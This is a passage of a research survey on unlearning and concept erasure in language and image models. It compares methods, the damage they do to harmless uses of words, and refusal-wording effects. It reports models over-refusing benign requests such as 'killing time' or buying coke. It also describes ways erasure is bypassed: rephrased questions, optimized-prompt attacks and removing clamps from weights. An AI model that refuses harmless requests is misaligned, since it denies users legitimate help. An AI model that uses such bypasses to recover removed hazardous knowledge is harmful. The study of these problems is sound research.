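Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on the full SUITE training set, which includes questions about the shuttle, questions that reuse the topic's words, questions of the same form, and general knowledge. The original model's average accuracy on all retain questions was 51.1%. Using the full training set raised average accuracy from 23.8% to 45.2% with GradDiff and from 46.9% to 49.8% with RMU, but lowered it slightly, from 40.8% to 39.8%, with NPO, a method that penalizes the answers to forget questions in a more controlled way. Forgetting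 also improved for most methods, but after RMU, each fact could still be recovered with some wording of the question.

JensUn++'s accuracy changed most on the questions about the shuttle, rising from 0% to 36%, close to the original 44%. This suggests that the earlier loss came largely from training data that did not mark where the topic ended.

It is less clear whether the questions about other uses of the words made a difference. In Peleg and colleagues' test with JensUn++, accuracy on other uses was 62% when training included these questions and 68% when it left them out, a difference of three questions. This result doesn't support their description of the questions as essential. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the questions about the shuttle had already supplied harmless examples containing "Challenger". If so, a model may not need examples of every sense of a word, as long as the retain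 set contains the word in some harmless use.

The damage to other uses was also small when Peleg and colleagues trained the model to forget all four SUITE topics in sequence. The other three were the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Averaged over the topics, accuracy on other uses was 64.0% in the original Llama model, 64.5% after GradDiff and 63.5% after JensUn++. Accuracy still fell on facts close to the forgotten topic, from 44.0% in the original model to 17.3% after GradDiff and 38.7% after JensUn++. After this training, the JensUn++ model still correctly gave Jobs's salary as Apple's chief executive, one dollar, but refused to say which friend had travelled to India with him in 1974, although nothing about the trip is medical.

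The improvement did not occur in every model. In Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on other uses fell from 59% to 53% with GradDiff and to 44% with PDU, another method that suppresses the forgotten answers.

### Forget-set words as triggers

Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. RMU trains the model to turn words from the forget set into a meaningless activation, and the model can do the same when one of these words appears in a harmless question.

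They tested this on versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19 and a frequent term in the forget set. The right answer stayed the same, and an irrelevant wrong answer should, if anything, make a question easier.

Accuracy fell instead. The "reduction rate" compared with the original model was 19.0 for RMU and averaged 23.3 over RMU and two variants. It averaged 43.3, ranging from 27.8 to 58.4, for six combinations of methods based on preference optimization, which train a model to disfavour the answers it should forget.

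The retain texts came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles published in 2016, so they could not have contained the name "SARS-CoV-2", which dates from 2020. In the formula above, q was zero for the full name, although its fragments could occur elsewhere. The experiment is therefore close to a worst case, and its main test used only one trigger word. The word also kept the same sense, referring to the virus in both sets, although it had no bearing on the exam question.

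To explain the effect, Dang and colleagues assume that a trigger word shifts the activation by a small random amount ε. For small shifts, the output changes by approximately Jε, where J measures how sensitive the output is to each entry of the activation. Larger shifts should therefore cause more mistakes, and accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as they increased c, which sets how far RMU pushes the forget activations. However, the derivation also assumes that the shifts average to zero, which doesn't fit RMU well because its training moves every forget activation towards the same vector.

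One proposed remedy adds random noise, during training, to the activations that the model has to match on retain texts. This makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances. The "recovery rate" for lost accuracy was 34.2 for RMU and averaged 66.3 across RMU and its variants, while scores on hazardous questions and on unaltered MMLU questions stayed about the same. Because the noise is the same kind for every word, the model can become less sensitive to disturbances without learning which uses of a word are harmful.

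### Forget and retain texts from the same field

One way to protect harmless uses is to take the retain texts from the same field as the forget texts. Chen and colleagues compared this with the usual choice, WikiText, again using Zephyr-7B. With texts from the same field, 20.8% of single words overlapped between the forget and retain sets in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity.

They measured forgetting with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%:

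| Model | Retain texts | Hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| RMU | WikiText | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| RMU | Same field | 44.8% | 51.9% |
| SRMU | WikiText | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| SRMU | Same field | 37.7% | 52.5% |

With unrelated retain texts, RMU brought the model close to guessing on hazardous questions. With retain texts from the same field, it lowered accuracy on those questions by less than half as much. In cybersecurity, where the overlap was greatest, accuracy fell only from 44.8% to 41.1%. With same-field texts, RMU's forget and retain terms apply to many of the same words, so protecting the harmless texts also protects some of the harmful knowledge. General ability also fell further, perhaps because the retain set no longer contained general text to preserve it.

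SRMU is the method that Chen and colleagues propose. It compares the average activations on the two sets and pushes hardest on the entries that are larger for forget texts:

importance = log(1 + forget average / retain average)

SRMU scales these values so that the largest is 1, then multiplies each by a random sign and a common strength to get the target for forget texts. It removed more of the hazardous knowledge than RMU at a similar MMLU score, so some of the conflict came from RMU's indiscriminate push. But SRMU still left much more of that knowledge in place than was left when the retain texts were unrelated.

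The results don't show how well either method preserved harmless biology, because the MMLU score averages over 57 subjects and Chen and colleagues did not report a separate score for harmless questions from the fields they used. Using a retain set from the same field weakened the forgetting, but it may or may not have preserved the knowledge that a doctor needs.

### One concept, two purposes

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) uses a benchmark of 2,583 pairs of responses covering 68 concepts, including cybersecurity, social engineering, encryption and disinformation. Each pair contains a harmful response and a harmless one about the same concept. In most pairs, the concept has the same meaning in both responses, so the benchmark tests dual use rather than differences in word sense.

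Kale and Harris first trained each model on both kinds of response, so that it would learn to produce the harmful ones, and then applied an unlearning method. A language model judged how harmful the answers to harmful questions were and how helpful the answers to harmless questions were. The separation score is the difference:

separation = average helpfulness − average harmfulness

It is calculated for each concept and then averaged with weights for the number of questions. A score near zero can mean that a model helps with everything or that it is useless for everything, so the two parts matter as much as the difference. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

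| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both kinds of response | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained to refuse harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained only on harmless responses | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, which makes the harmful responses less likely and the harmless ones more likely, removed most of the harm but also most of the help. RMU kept much more of the help, which fell from 0.59 to 0.52. Its separation between help and harm was 0.31, half that of the model that had never seen the harmful responses. The shortfall came about equally from less helpful answers (0.15) and more harmful ones (0.16).

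The last row shows that a model of this size can help with harmless uses of these concepts while giving few harmful answers. It doesn't show that unlearning could achieve the same result, because this model had no newly learned harmful responses to remove. The model trained to refuse also beat RMU, but its training included refusing the benchmark's harmful prompts, and Kale and Harris did not test whether it had lost the underlying ability.

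RMU improved the separation between the two purposes at all three sizes of Qwen2.5 model, but the improvement did not increase steadily with size. The separation score after unlearning rose from 0.26 in the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.37 with 7 billion and 0.53 with 32 billion. The score before unlearning also rose, from −0.13 to 0.08 and 0.17, so the improvements were 0.39, 0.29 and 0.36.

Some concepts were much harder to separate than others, and which ones were hardest depended on the model. "Automation" was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods in the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four methods in Llama. Testing an intervention on one concept or model may therefore poorly predict its effect on others.

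Kale and Harris list several reasons for caution. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful responses and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a method could separate them partly by writing style. Many of the harmless responses are about education or defence, which makes the contrast easier than in some real cases. The test questions come from the training responses, so a good score may partly reflect memory. The judge, GPT-5.4, is from the same family as GPT-5 and may favour the style of the harmless responses. All methods used the same untuned settings. The benchmark leaves out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism. The paper describes the scores in one place as averages over three runs and in another as single runs, so it is unclear how stable they are.

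### Safety training that reacts to words

Safety training has a similar problem, although it aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, not necessarily to remove the knowledge behind them. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) includes 250 harmless questions of ten kinds, 25 of which contain homonyms. One was about where to buy a can of coke, and Llama 2 responded that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs.

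The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 completely refused 28% of the homonym questions and partly refused another 24% when given its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Without that prompt, both figures fell to 8%. GPT-4 refused none. Because the same Llama 2 weights could answer many of the refused questions once the prompt was removed, the refusals do not show that the model was unable to tell the senses apart.

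When asked for good ways of killing time at an airport, Llama 2 partially refused. It first declined to promote harmful activities, then suggested ways to pass the time. The suggestions fit the figurative meaning, but the word "killing" still triggered a refusal. Röttger and colleagues call this "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases. Questions that placed a violent act in a safe context, such as killing someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, were harder for the model than homonyms. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 completely refused 24 of 25 such questions, even though it mostly recognized the context.

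More recent research traces part of the problem to the wording of the training responses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of why the request is harmful. They tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety responses. These are the shares of requests that Llama-3.1-8B then answered:

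| Safety responses used in training | Harmless requests in XSTest | Harmful requests in AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 4% |

Leaving out the stock phrase greatly reduced false refusals, and explanations that named the requested act reduced them further. Safety fell slightly on AdvBench and more on MaliciousInstruct, a second set of harmful requests, where the share answered rose from 2% with the full refusal to 6% with the explanation alone. A model trained with the stock phrase refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained only on explanations gave instructions. Kim and Kim argue that attaching a fixed phrase to many different requests encourages a model to rely on surface features they share.

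Their figures cover all ten kinds of XSTest question, so they don't isolate homonyms. They also come from small research models with little safety training, so they don't show how often current commercial assistants refuse.

Changing the wording of refusals in the training data does not always reduce false refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B either on fixed refusals or on varied responses that explained the harm in each request. The two versions had similar rates of false refusal on XSTest, even though the varied responses made the model safer and helped it stay safe during later training. Kim and Kim, who did find fewer false refusals, used a different base model, different safety data, and 256 harmful examples rather than 1,000. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

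## Can an intervention that depends on context avoid the damage?

RMU can learn to treat two uses of a word differently, but it still made a model produce gibberish when harmless questions contained "Challenger". Other researchers have tried to build the distinction into the edit. Some make the deleted direction perpendicular to the directions for the uses they want to keep. Others apply the edit only when a detector fires, or choose a direction or layer for each input. Hardly any of these researchers test word senses, and most of the evidence concerns behaviours, topics or objects in images.

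### Deleting only what the kept uses lack

Let t be the activation or direction to remove, and take a list of activations to keep. Their span is the set of all weighted sums of them. If the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that cover this span, the part of t outside it is

t⊥ = t − RRᵀt

and the edit deletes t⊥ instead of t:

h' = h − [(t⊥·h)/(t⊥·t⊥)] t⊥

Any activation in the retained span has a dot product of zero with t⊥, so the edit leaves it exactly as it was.

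In the "kill" example, let t be the harmful activation (3, 0, 2) and let the benign one, (3, 2, 0), be the only one on the list. Their dot product is 9 and the benign squared length is 13, so

t⊥ = (3, 0, 2) − (9/13)(3, 2, 0) = (0.92, −1.38, 2)

The benign activation stays at (3, 2, 0), whereas deleting t itself removed 48% of the benign activation's squared length. The harmful activation becomes (2.08, 1.38, 0), which is 9/13 times the benign one. Later layers would therefore receive a weaker version of "stop a program" whenever the text meant "end a life".

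The guarantee covers only what is on the list. "Kill time", with activation (3, 0, 0, 2), is not on it and loses about 9% of its squared length, becoming (2.62, 0.57, −0.82, 2). Adding it to the list protects it too, but reduces the squared length of t⊥, the part of t outside the span, from 6.8 to 5.6.

When the harmful and benign activations nearly coincide, little is left to delete. For two activations of equal length with cosine c, t⊥ keeps a fraction 1 − c² of t's squared length. This is 52% in the example, where c is 0.69, but only 10% when c is 0.95. The edit removes only what distinguishes the harmful use from the benign one. That is enough if this difference makes the use harmful, but the edit leaves in place any harmful knowledge that both uses share, such as a lethal dose. A small t⊥ is also hard to estimate, because errors in the measured averages can be as large as the vector.

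### Results in image generators

The clearest tests come from image generators, where researchers can name the concepts to keep and check the pictures. In Stable Diffusion, attention layers pass information from the prompt to the network that forms the image, and each prompt token contributes a "value" vector. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, edit these vectors with a softer version of the projection, called CARE:

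d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

The rows of B are value vectors for M concepts to keep, usually six, called anchors. A very small γ makes d parallel to t⊥, and a very large one makes it parallel to t. CARE then deletes the component of a token's vector along d, but only to the extent that the vector resembles t, so the deletion already depends on context to some degree.

The comparison below is with AdaVD, an earlier method that deletes t itself. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt and should drop for the erased concept. FID measures the distance between two sets of images and should stay low for the kept concept.

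| Erased | CLIP score before | AdaVD | CARE | Kept | FID, AdaVD | FID, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.5 | 20.3 | 19.4 | Mickey Mouse | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Van Gogh's style | 29.2 | 24.9 | 23.6 | Caravaggio's style | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Bruce Lee | 30.8 | 20.7 | 18.4 | Tom Cruise | 13.1 | 5.9 |

CARE did slightly worse than AdaVD on a few kept concepts, such as Andy Warhol's style after the removal of Van Gogh's. It also erased Mickey Mouse less completely when Snoopy was erased at the same time (22.6 against 19.9). Oddly, after CARE erased Snoopy alone, the CLIP score for SpongeBob fell from 27.3 to 22.7, although CARE's FID for SpongeBob was better than AdaVD's. The drop disappeared when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together, so it may be a mistake in the data, but it is a reason not to rely on FID alone.

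Two further tests show the near-coincidence problem. In the first test, Bruce Lee's CLIP score stayed at about 30 with γ at 0.1 or below, so the method protected the other faces but erased almost nothing. With γ at 0.2, the score fell to 17.2. In the second, replacing the anchors with concepts closely related to the target raised the score from 17.2 to 22.9, because the protected span then contained much of what the method was supposed to delete.

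Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, apply the same constraint to a weight matrix W. They choose a harmless replacement c* for the target's vector c and set

W' = W + W(c* − c)(c⊥)ᵀ/(c⊥·c⊥)

where c⊥ is the part of c outside the retained span. Kept concepts give the same output as before, and the target gives the output of its replacement. Near-coincidence has a different cost here. The target always moves all the way, but the size of the change to W grows as 1/|c⊥|. At a cosine of 0.95, it is about three times what it would be for perpendicular vectors with the same replacement, and any unlisted concept with a component along c⊥ feels the difference.

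When the double projection was used to erase each of ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image classifier recognized the erased object in 0.8% of pictures on average, down from 85.9%. Accuracy on the other nine fell by 2.4 percentage points. With UCE, a method that balances erasure against preservation in a single least-squares formula, the classifier still recognized the erased object in 7.8% of pictures, and accuracy on the others fell by 6.7 points. In FLUX, a newer generator, the double projection reduced recognition of the erased object to 1.0% and lowered accuracy on the others by 0.6 points, compared with 23.9% and 2.2 points for UCE.

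The 2.4-point loss is unexpected, because in theory there should be none. Zhang and colleagues point out that the matrix receives each word's vector after a position signal has been added and the text encoder's attention has mixed in the other words. The vector for "church" in an actual prompt therefore differs slightly from the one on the list. In FLUX, they edited the embedding layer instead, before either change occurs.

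In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) delete several directions at once, each perpendicular to the retained span, and search for prompts that bring the concept back. Their example is a generator that can no longer draw a garbage truck but can still draw a tow truck. Direct prompts for a garbage truck succeeded 96% of the time before the edit and never afterwards. An attack that optimizes the prompt's vectors still succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 95% for AdaVD. Most of that improvement came from the search for additional directions. Removing only the perpendicular constraint raised the attack's success rate to 11% and made general image quality only slightly worse.

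Saha and colleagues retain about 40,000 vocabulary items per target, many more than the space has dimensions. Vectors for that many words would normally span the whole space and leave no direction to delete. A working method can therefore protect only the most important directions, which makes its guarantee approximate. Zhang and colleagues bound the possible damage to a kept concept in this case, and their bound grows with the strength of the strongest unprotected direction.

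A sparse autoencoder can help choose which features to protect. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) switches off the features for nudity, identifies which other features change as a result, and protects the ones that change most. It then subtracts only the part of the nudity features that lies outside the span of the protected features. On a set of risky prompts, a detector found 5 exposed body parts instead of 646, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions hardly changed (31.33 against 31.34).

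### What may not carry over to language models

None of these experiments removes one sense of a word and keeps another. Snoopy and Mickey Mouse have different names, so their vectors differ from the start. But the two senses of "bank" start with the same lookup vector, so editing at the embedding layer, which gave FLUX its cleaner results, would change both senses or neither. The edit has to come later, after context has separated the senses, but by then the vectors also vary from sentence to sentence, so a fixed list protects them less exactly. Saha and colleagues name context-dependent concepts as a limitation of working with single vocabulary items.

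The list of what to preserve is also a bigger problem for language models. An image model can pass the test by keeping nine other objects or six other faces, but a language model has to keep every ordinary use of a word, including uses nobody thought to list. The projection also relies on the assumption of universality, but an activation recorded for "kill a process" in programming manuals may not span what the model computes for the same phrase in a novel.

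*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a language-model counterpart, AlphaSteer, which learns a steering vector for each input, constrained to be zero on benign activations. It makes the model refuse malicious requests without affecting ordinary ones. However, this changes only how the model responds and does not remove the knowledge or word sense behind the request.

### Waiting for a detector

An edit cannot damage the model's output on a text if it stays off for that text. Conditional clamping uses the features of a sparse autoencoder to switch the edit on. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, applied it to hazardous biology in Gemma-2-2B. They counted how often each of 16,000 features fired on hazardous and on safe biology texts, discarded those that fired on the safe texts more than very rarely, and from the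 rest kept those that fired most often on the hazardous texts.

An earlier version of the method set each chosen feature to a negative value whenever it was above zero. Khoriaty and colleagues found that features are seldom exactly zero, so this rule acts too often. Their "Clamp Prime" raises the threshold slightly. Their "Refusal Clamp" watches ten features, and if any of them exceeds 0.05, it sets one different feature, which an automatic labelling tool had associated with refusal, to −500. These are the best results for each method:

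| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Refusal Clamp brought the model closest to the 25% expected from guessing on the hazardous questions, but it lowered the general-knowledge score by 3.6 points, while RMU did not lower it. The two were almost level, at 0.82 and 0.81, on a combined score that rewards both forgetting and retention. The general questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they barely test knowledge of harmless biology. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also slightly favours clamping, because they chose its features using safe biology texts, whereas RMU used only general Wikipedia text for retention.

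Setting a refusal feature to a large negative number should, if anything, make refusals less likely. But on the one question attacked with an optimized prompt, the model produced gibberish. The damage seems to come from the size of the change, and changing almost any feature by that much might have the same effect. If so, the method's precision depends entirely on when the intervention is applied.

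Conditional activation steering (CAST), from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, separates the switch from the action in a similar way. It uses two vectors. A condition vector c represents a kind of input, such as harmful requests, and a behaviour vector v represents what the model should do about it, such as refuse:

h' = h + αv if sim(h, projection of h onto c) > θ, and h' = h otherwise

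Here sim is the cosine. With the harmful "kill" activation as the condition vector, the harmful use scores 1 and the benign use 0.69, so a threshold of 0.85 would separate them. The test fails with (0, −1, 1), a condition vector that contrasts the two senses and should work better. The two uses have cosines of 0.39 and −0.39 with this vector, but both score 0.39 because the cosine between an activation and its own projection is never negative. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes the test as a cosine with c itself, which keeps the sign and so separates the two uses.

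Lee and colleagues built a condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of ordinary instructions, then searched for the best layer and threshold. Adding the refusal vector to every input made a small Qwen model refuse even to name two countries that use the euro. When the vector was added only to inputs that met the condition, the model answered, though its answer began with the European Union. The harmless prompts had little in common with the harmful ones, so a detector could separate them by topic. Requests such as "kill a Python process" would be a much harder test.

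In *GAPS*, a newer study of concepts closer to single words, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from mentioning seven concepts, including "cloud", "church" and "book". For each concept, they derived a steering vector from 700 sentences about it and 700 about the other six. In Gemma-3 4B, CAST left 65% of the original mentions. They then added a second switch for each entry of the activation, which steers the entry only if its current value is more typical of texts with the concept than of texts without it. They also added a fixed filter that leaves out entries with no reliable information about the concept. Together, the switch and filter lowered the figure to 49%.

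The intervention did little damage to the model. The average probability the model gave to correct exam answers fell from 0.586 to 0.582, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.1 to 16.6. But half the mentions remained, and in the smaller Qwen-3 1.7B the extra switches helped less, reducing the share that remained from 67% to 61%. Fereidouni and colleagues did not test other senses. The contrasting sentences were about footballs, babies and balloons, so the method had no examples showing that it should spare cloud computing.

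### Choosing a direction or a layer for each input

If a concept has different directions in different contexts, an edit could use the direction that fits the context. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for steering. It collects activations from truthful and untruthful answers at selected attention heads, divides each group into two to six clusters, and pairs every untruthful cluster with a truthful one. The difference between the two cluster centres in each pair gives a direction.

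The directions depend on how the clusters are paired. Suppose the untruthful clusters lie at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the truthful ones at (1, 3) and (9, 3). Pairing each untruthful cluster with the nearer truthful one gives the directions (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which have a cosine of 0.8. The opposite pairing gives (9, 3) and (−9, 3), with a cosine of −0.8. Both pairings give the same average direction, (0, 3), which an ordinary difference in means would use. IDEEA chooses the pairing whose directions agree most, on the grounds that they should all represent the same concept.

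For a new input, one version uses the nearest cluster's direction. Another, "min-perp", uses the direction with the smallest part perpendicular to the current activation, to disturb the input's meaning as little as possible. Wang and colleagues tested both on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored them by multiplying the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones. Averaged over six models, min-perp improved this score by 34.2% and the nearest-cluster version by 28.5%. SEA, the best method with a fixed operation, improved it by 17.4%, though it scored highest on two of the six models.

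Part of the gain came from avoiding collateral damage. In Llama 2 7B, steering with one average direction raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, while min-perp lowered it to 15%. Giving the method more freedom, by letting it combine any untruthful cluster with any truthful one for each input, made it do worse than the nearest-cluster version on every model. Wang and colleagues also warn that steering at early layers shifts the activations that later heads receive, so the clusters fitted in advance may no longer match them.

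The best layer can also vary. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested every layer for each question in 13 datasets about model behaviour and measured "steerability", the rate at which the preference for the desired answer grows with steering strength. Using the best layer for each question would have raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. On average, that layer was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 away in Qwen, which has 40.

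The best layer for a prompt is not known at the time of use, so a small network predicts it from an embedding of the prompt. In Llama, this raised steerability from 1.26 to 1.50, and the share of questions on which the model responded in the right direction from 75% to 85%. Predicting a separate steering vector for each input raised steerability further, to 2.10 with a fixed layer and 2.36 when the layer was also predicted.

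These methods add a direction rather than delete one, and they intervene on every input. IDEEA picks the most suitable truthfulness direction but cannot leave an input unchanged. For an ambiguous word, the most important choice is to leave the benign sense alone, so a version for word senses would also need a detector to distinguish them.

### Does the detector do all the work?

A detector that can distinguish "kill a person" from "kill a process" has already solved the problem that made deletion risky. Once it fires, the researcher could refuse the request, replace the activation or, as with Refusal Clamp, push some feature to −500, so the choice of direction would hardly matter. On this view, context-dependent editing is a content filter inside the model and makes the same kinds of errors as other filters.

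The number of those errors depends on how common each use is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uses of "kill" are harmful, and a detector triggers on 95% of the harmful uses and 2% of the benign ones. It triggers on 95 harmful uses and 198 benign ones, so most of the edits are mistakes, and it misses five harmful uses. Ablation without a detector would change all 9,900 benign uses if each had a component along the deleted direction, so the detector spares 98% of them. But ablation might remove only a small part of each activation, while a drastic edit can ruin the answer in the 198 benign cases.

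Errors also accumulate over a text. If a detector checks every token and wrongly fires on one in a thousand, about 10% of harmless 100-token texts will set it off at least once, assuming the errors are independent. In CAST, a single trigger applies the behaviour vector to everything the model generates afterwards.

An intervention that depends on context can still help, even though the objection is right that the detector supplies most of the precision, because detecting a use is easier than removing it cleanly. A detector needs only one reliable difference between two uses. In the example, it can use the third coordinate minus the second, which is 2 for the harmful activation and −2 for the benign one. Removal has to find every copy of the information and leave behind an activation that later layers can still use. Evidence from real words supports this. Ait Hou and Hwa could usually read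 a word's sense from selective neurons, but restricting an edit to those neurons did little to protect the other sense.

An imperfect predictor can still be useful. The layer predictor in *Where to Steer* was only moderately accurate, and Gadgil and colleagues say it succeeded because the second- or third-best layer is often still better than the fixed one. Even so, its 19% improvement in Llama was about a third of what perfect choices would have achieved, and its 12% improvement in Qwen was about a seventh. Mistakes also matter more when choosing between senses than between layers, because no second-best sense of "bank" would work almost as well as the right one.

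A harder problem is that most detectors are directions or features. A condition vector fitted on one kind of text can fail on another, just as the factuality probe reversed during a conversation about chakras. Detectors that read the model's activations also have trouble when the disambiguating word comes late. They can still fire at the end of the prompt and change the answer, but by then the model has already processed the earlier tokens. A separate encoder that reads the whole prompt first avoids this. Gadgil and colleagues used one, and it predicted the best layer more accurately than the model's own first-layer activations did.

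A conditional edit removes nothing when its detector doesn't fire. Someone who avoids the expected wording gets the original model, as people did with RMU when they asked about the Challenger disaster without naming it. Khoriaty and colleagues add that anyone who has a model's weights can take the clamp out. This may be acceptable if the aim is to keep a harmful answer from ordinary users, but not if the knowledge itself has to be removed.

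### Homonyms, related senses and dual use

Homonyms are the most promising case. A projection that protects the riverside sense of "bank" should still be able to delete much of the lending sense. The sense in use is probably also easiest to detect for homonyms, as Cevoli and colleagues' results for "bark" suggest. However, none of these studies has deleted one sense and tested the other.

Related senses are harder for projection than for detection. The more two senses share, the smaller t⊥ becomes, which probably also explains CARE's weaker erasure with closely related anchors. A detector needs only the part that differs, but it may also become less reliable when senses are related. This happened with "shade", although that word also had more labels to choose from. Choosing a direction for each input might help when the senses form separate clusters, but less when they blend together.

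Projection and detection can both fail on dual-use requests. If a nurse and a poisoner ask the same question, protecting the nurse's request also puts the poisoner's inside the retained span. The component left to remove, t⊥, is then zero, and a detector can't separate the two requests because they are identical. When the wording does give a clue, as with "kill weeds", detection works as it does for word senses.

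An input-dependent method can still choose a better response to the ambiguous request. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a steering vector for each query to a model that handles images and text. They argue that a single average vector can't serve every case, because the safe response to a request for help with a crime is to decline, while the safe response to a question about money, law or health is often to answer with care and recommend an expert. The network learns different vectors for the two kinds of query. A nurse and a poisoner who sent the same request would both get a more useful reply from such a model than from one that refuses.
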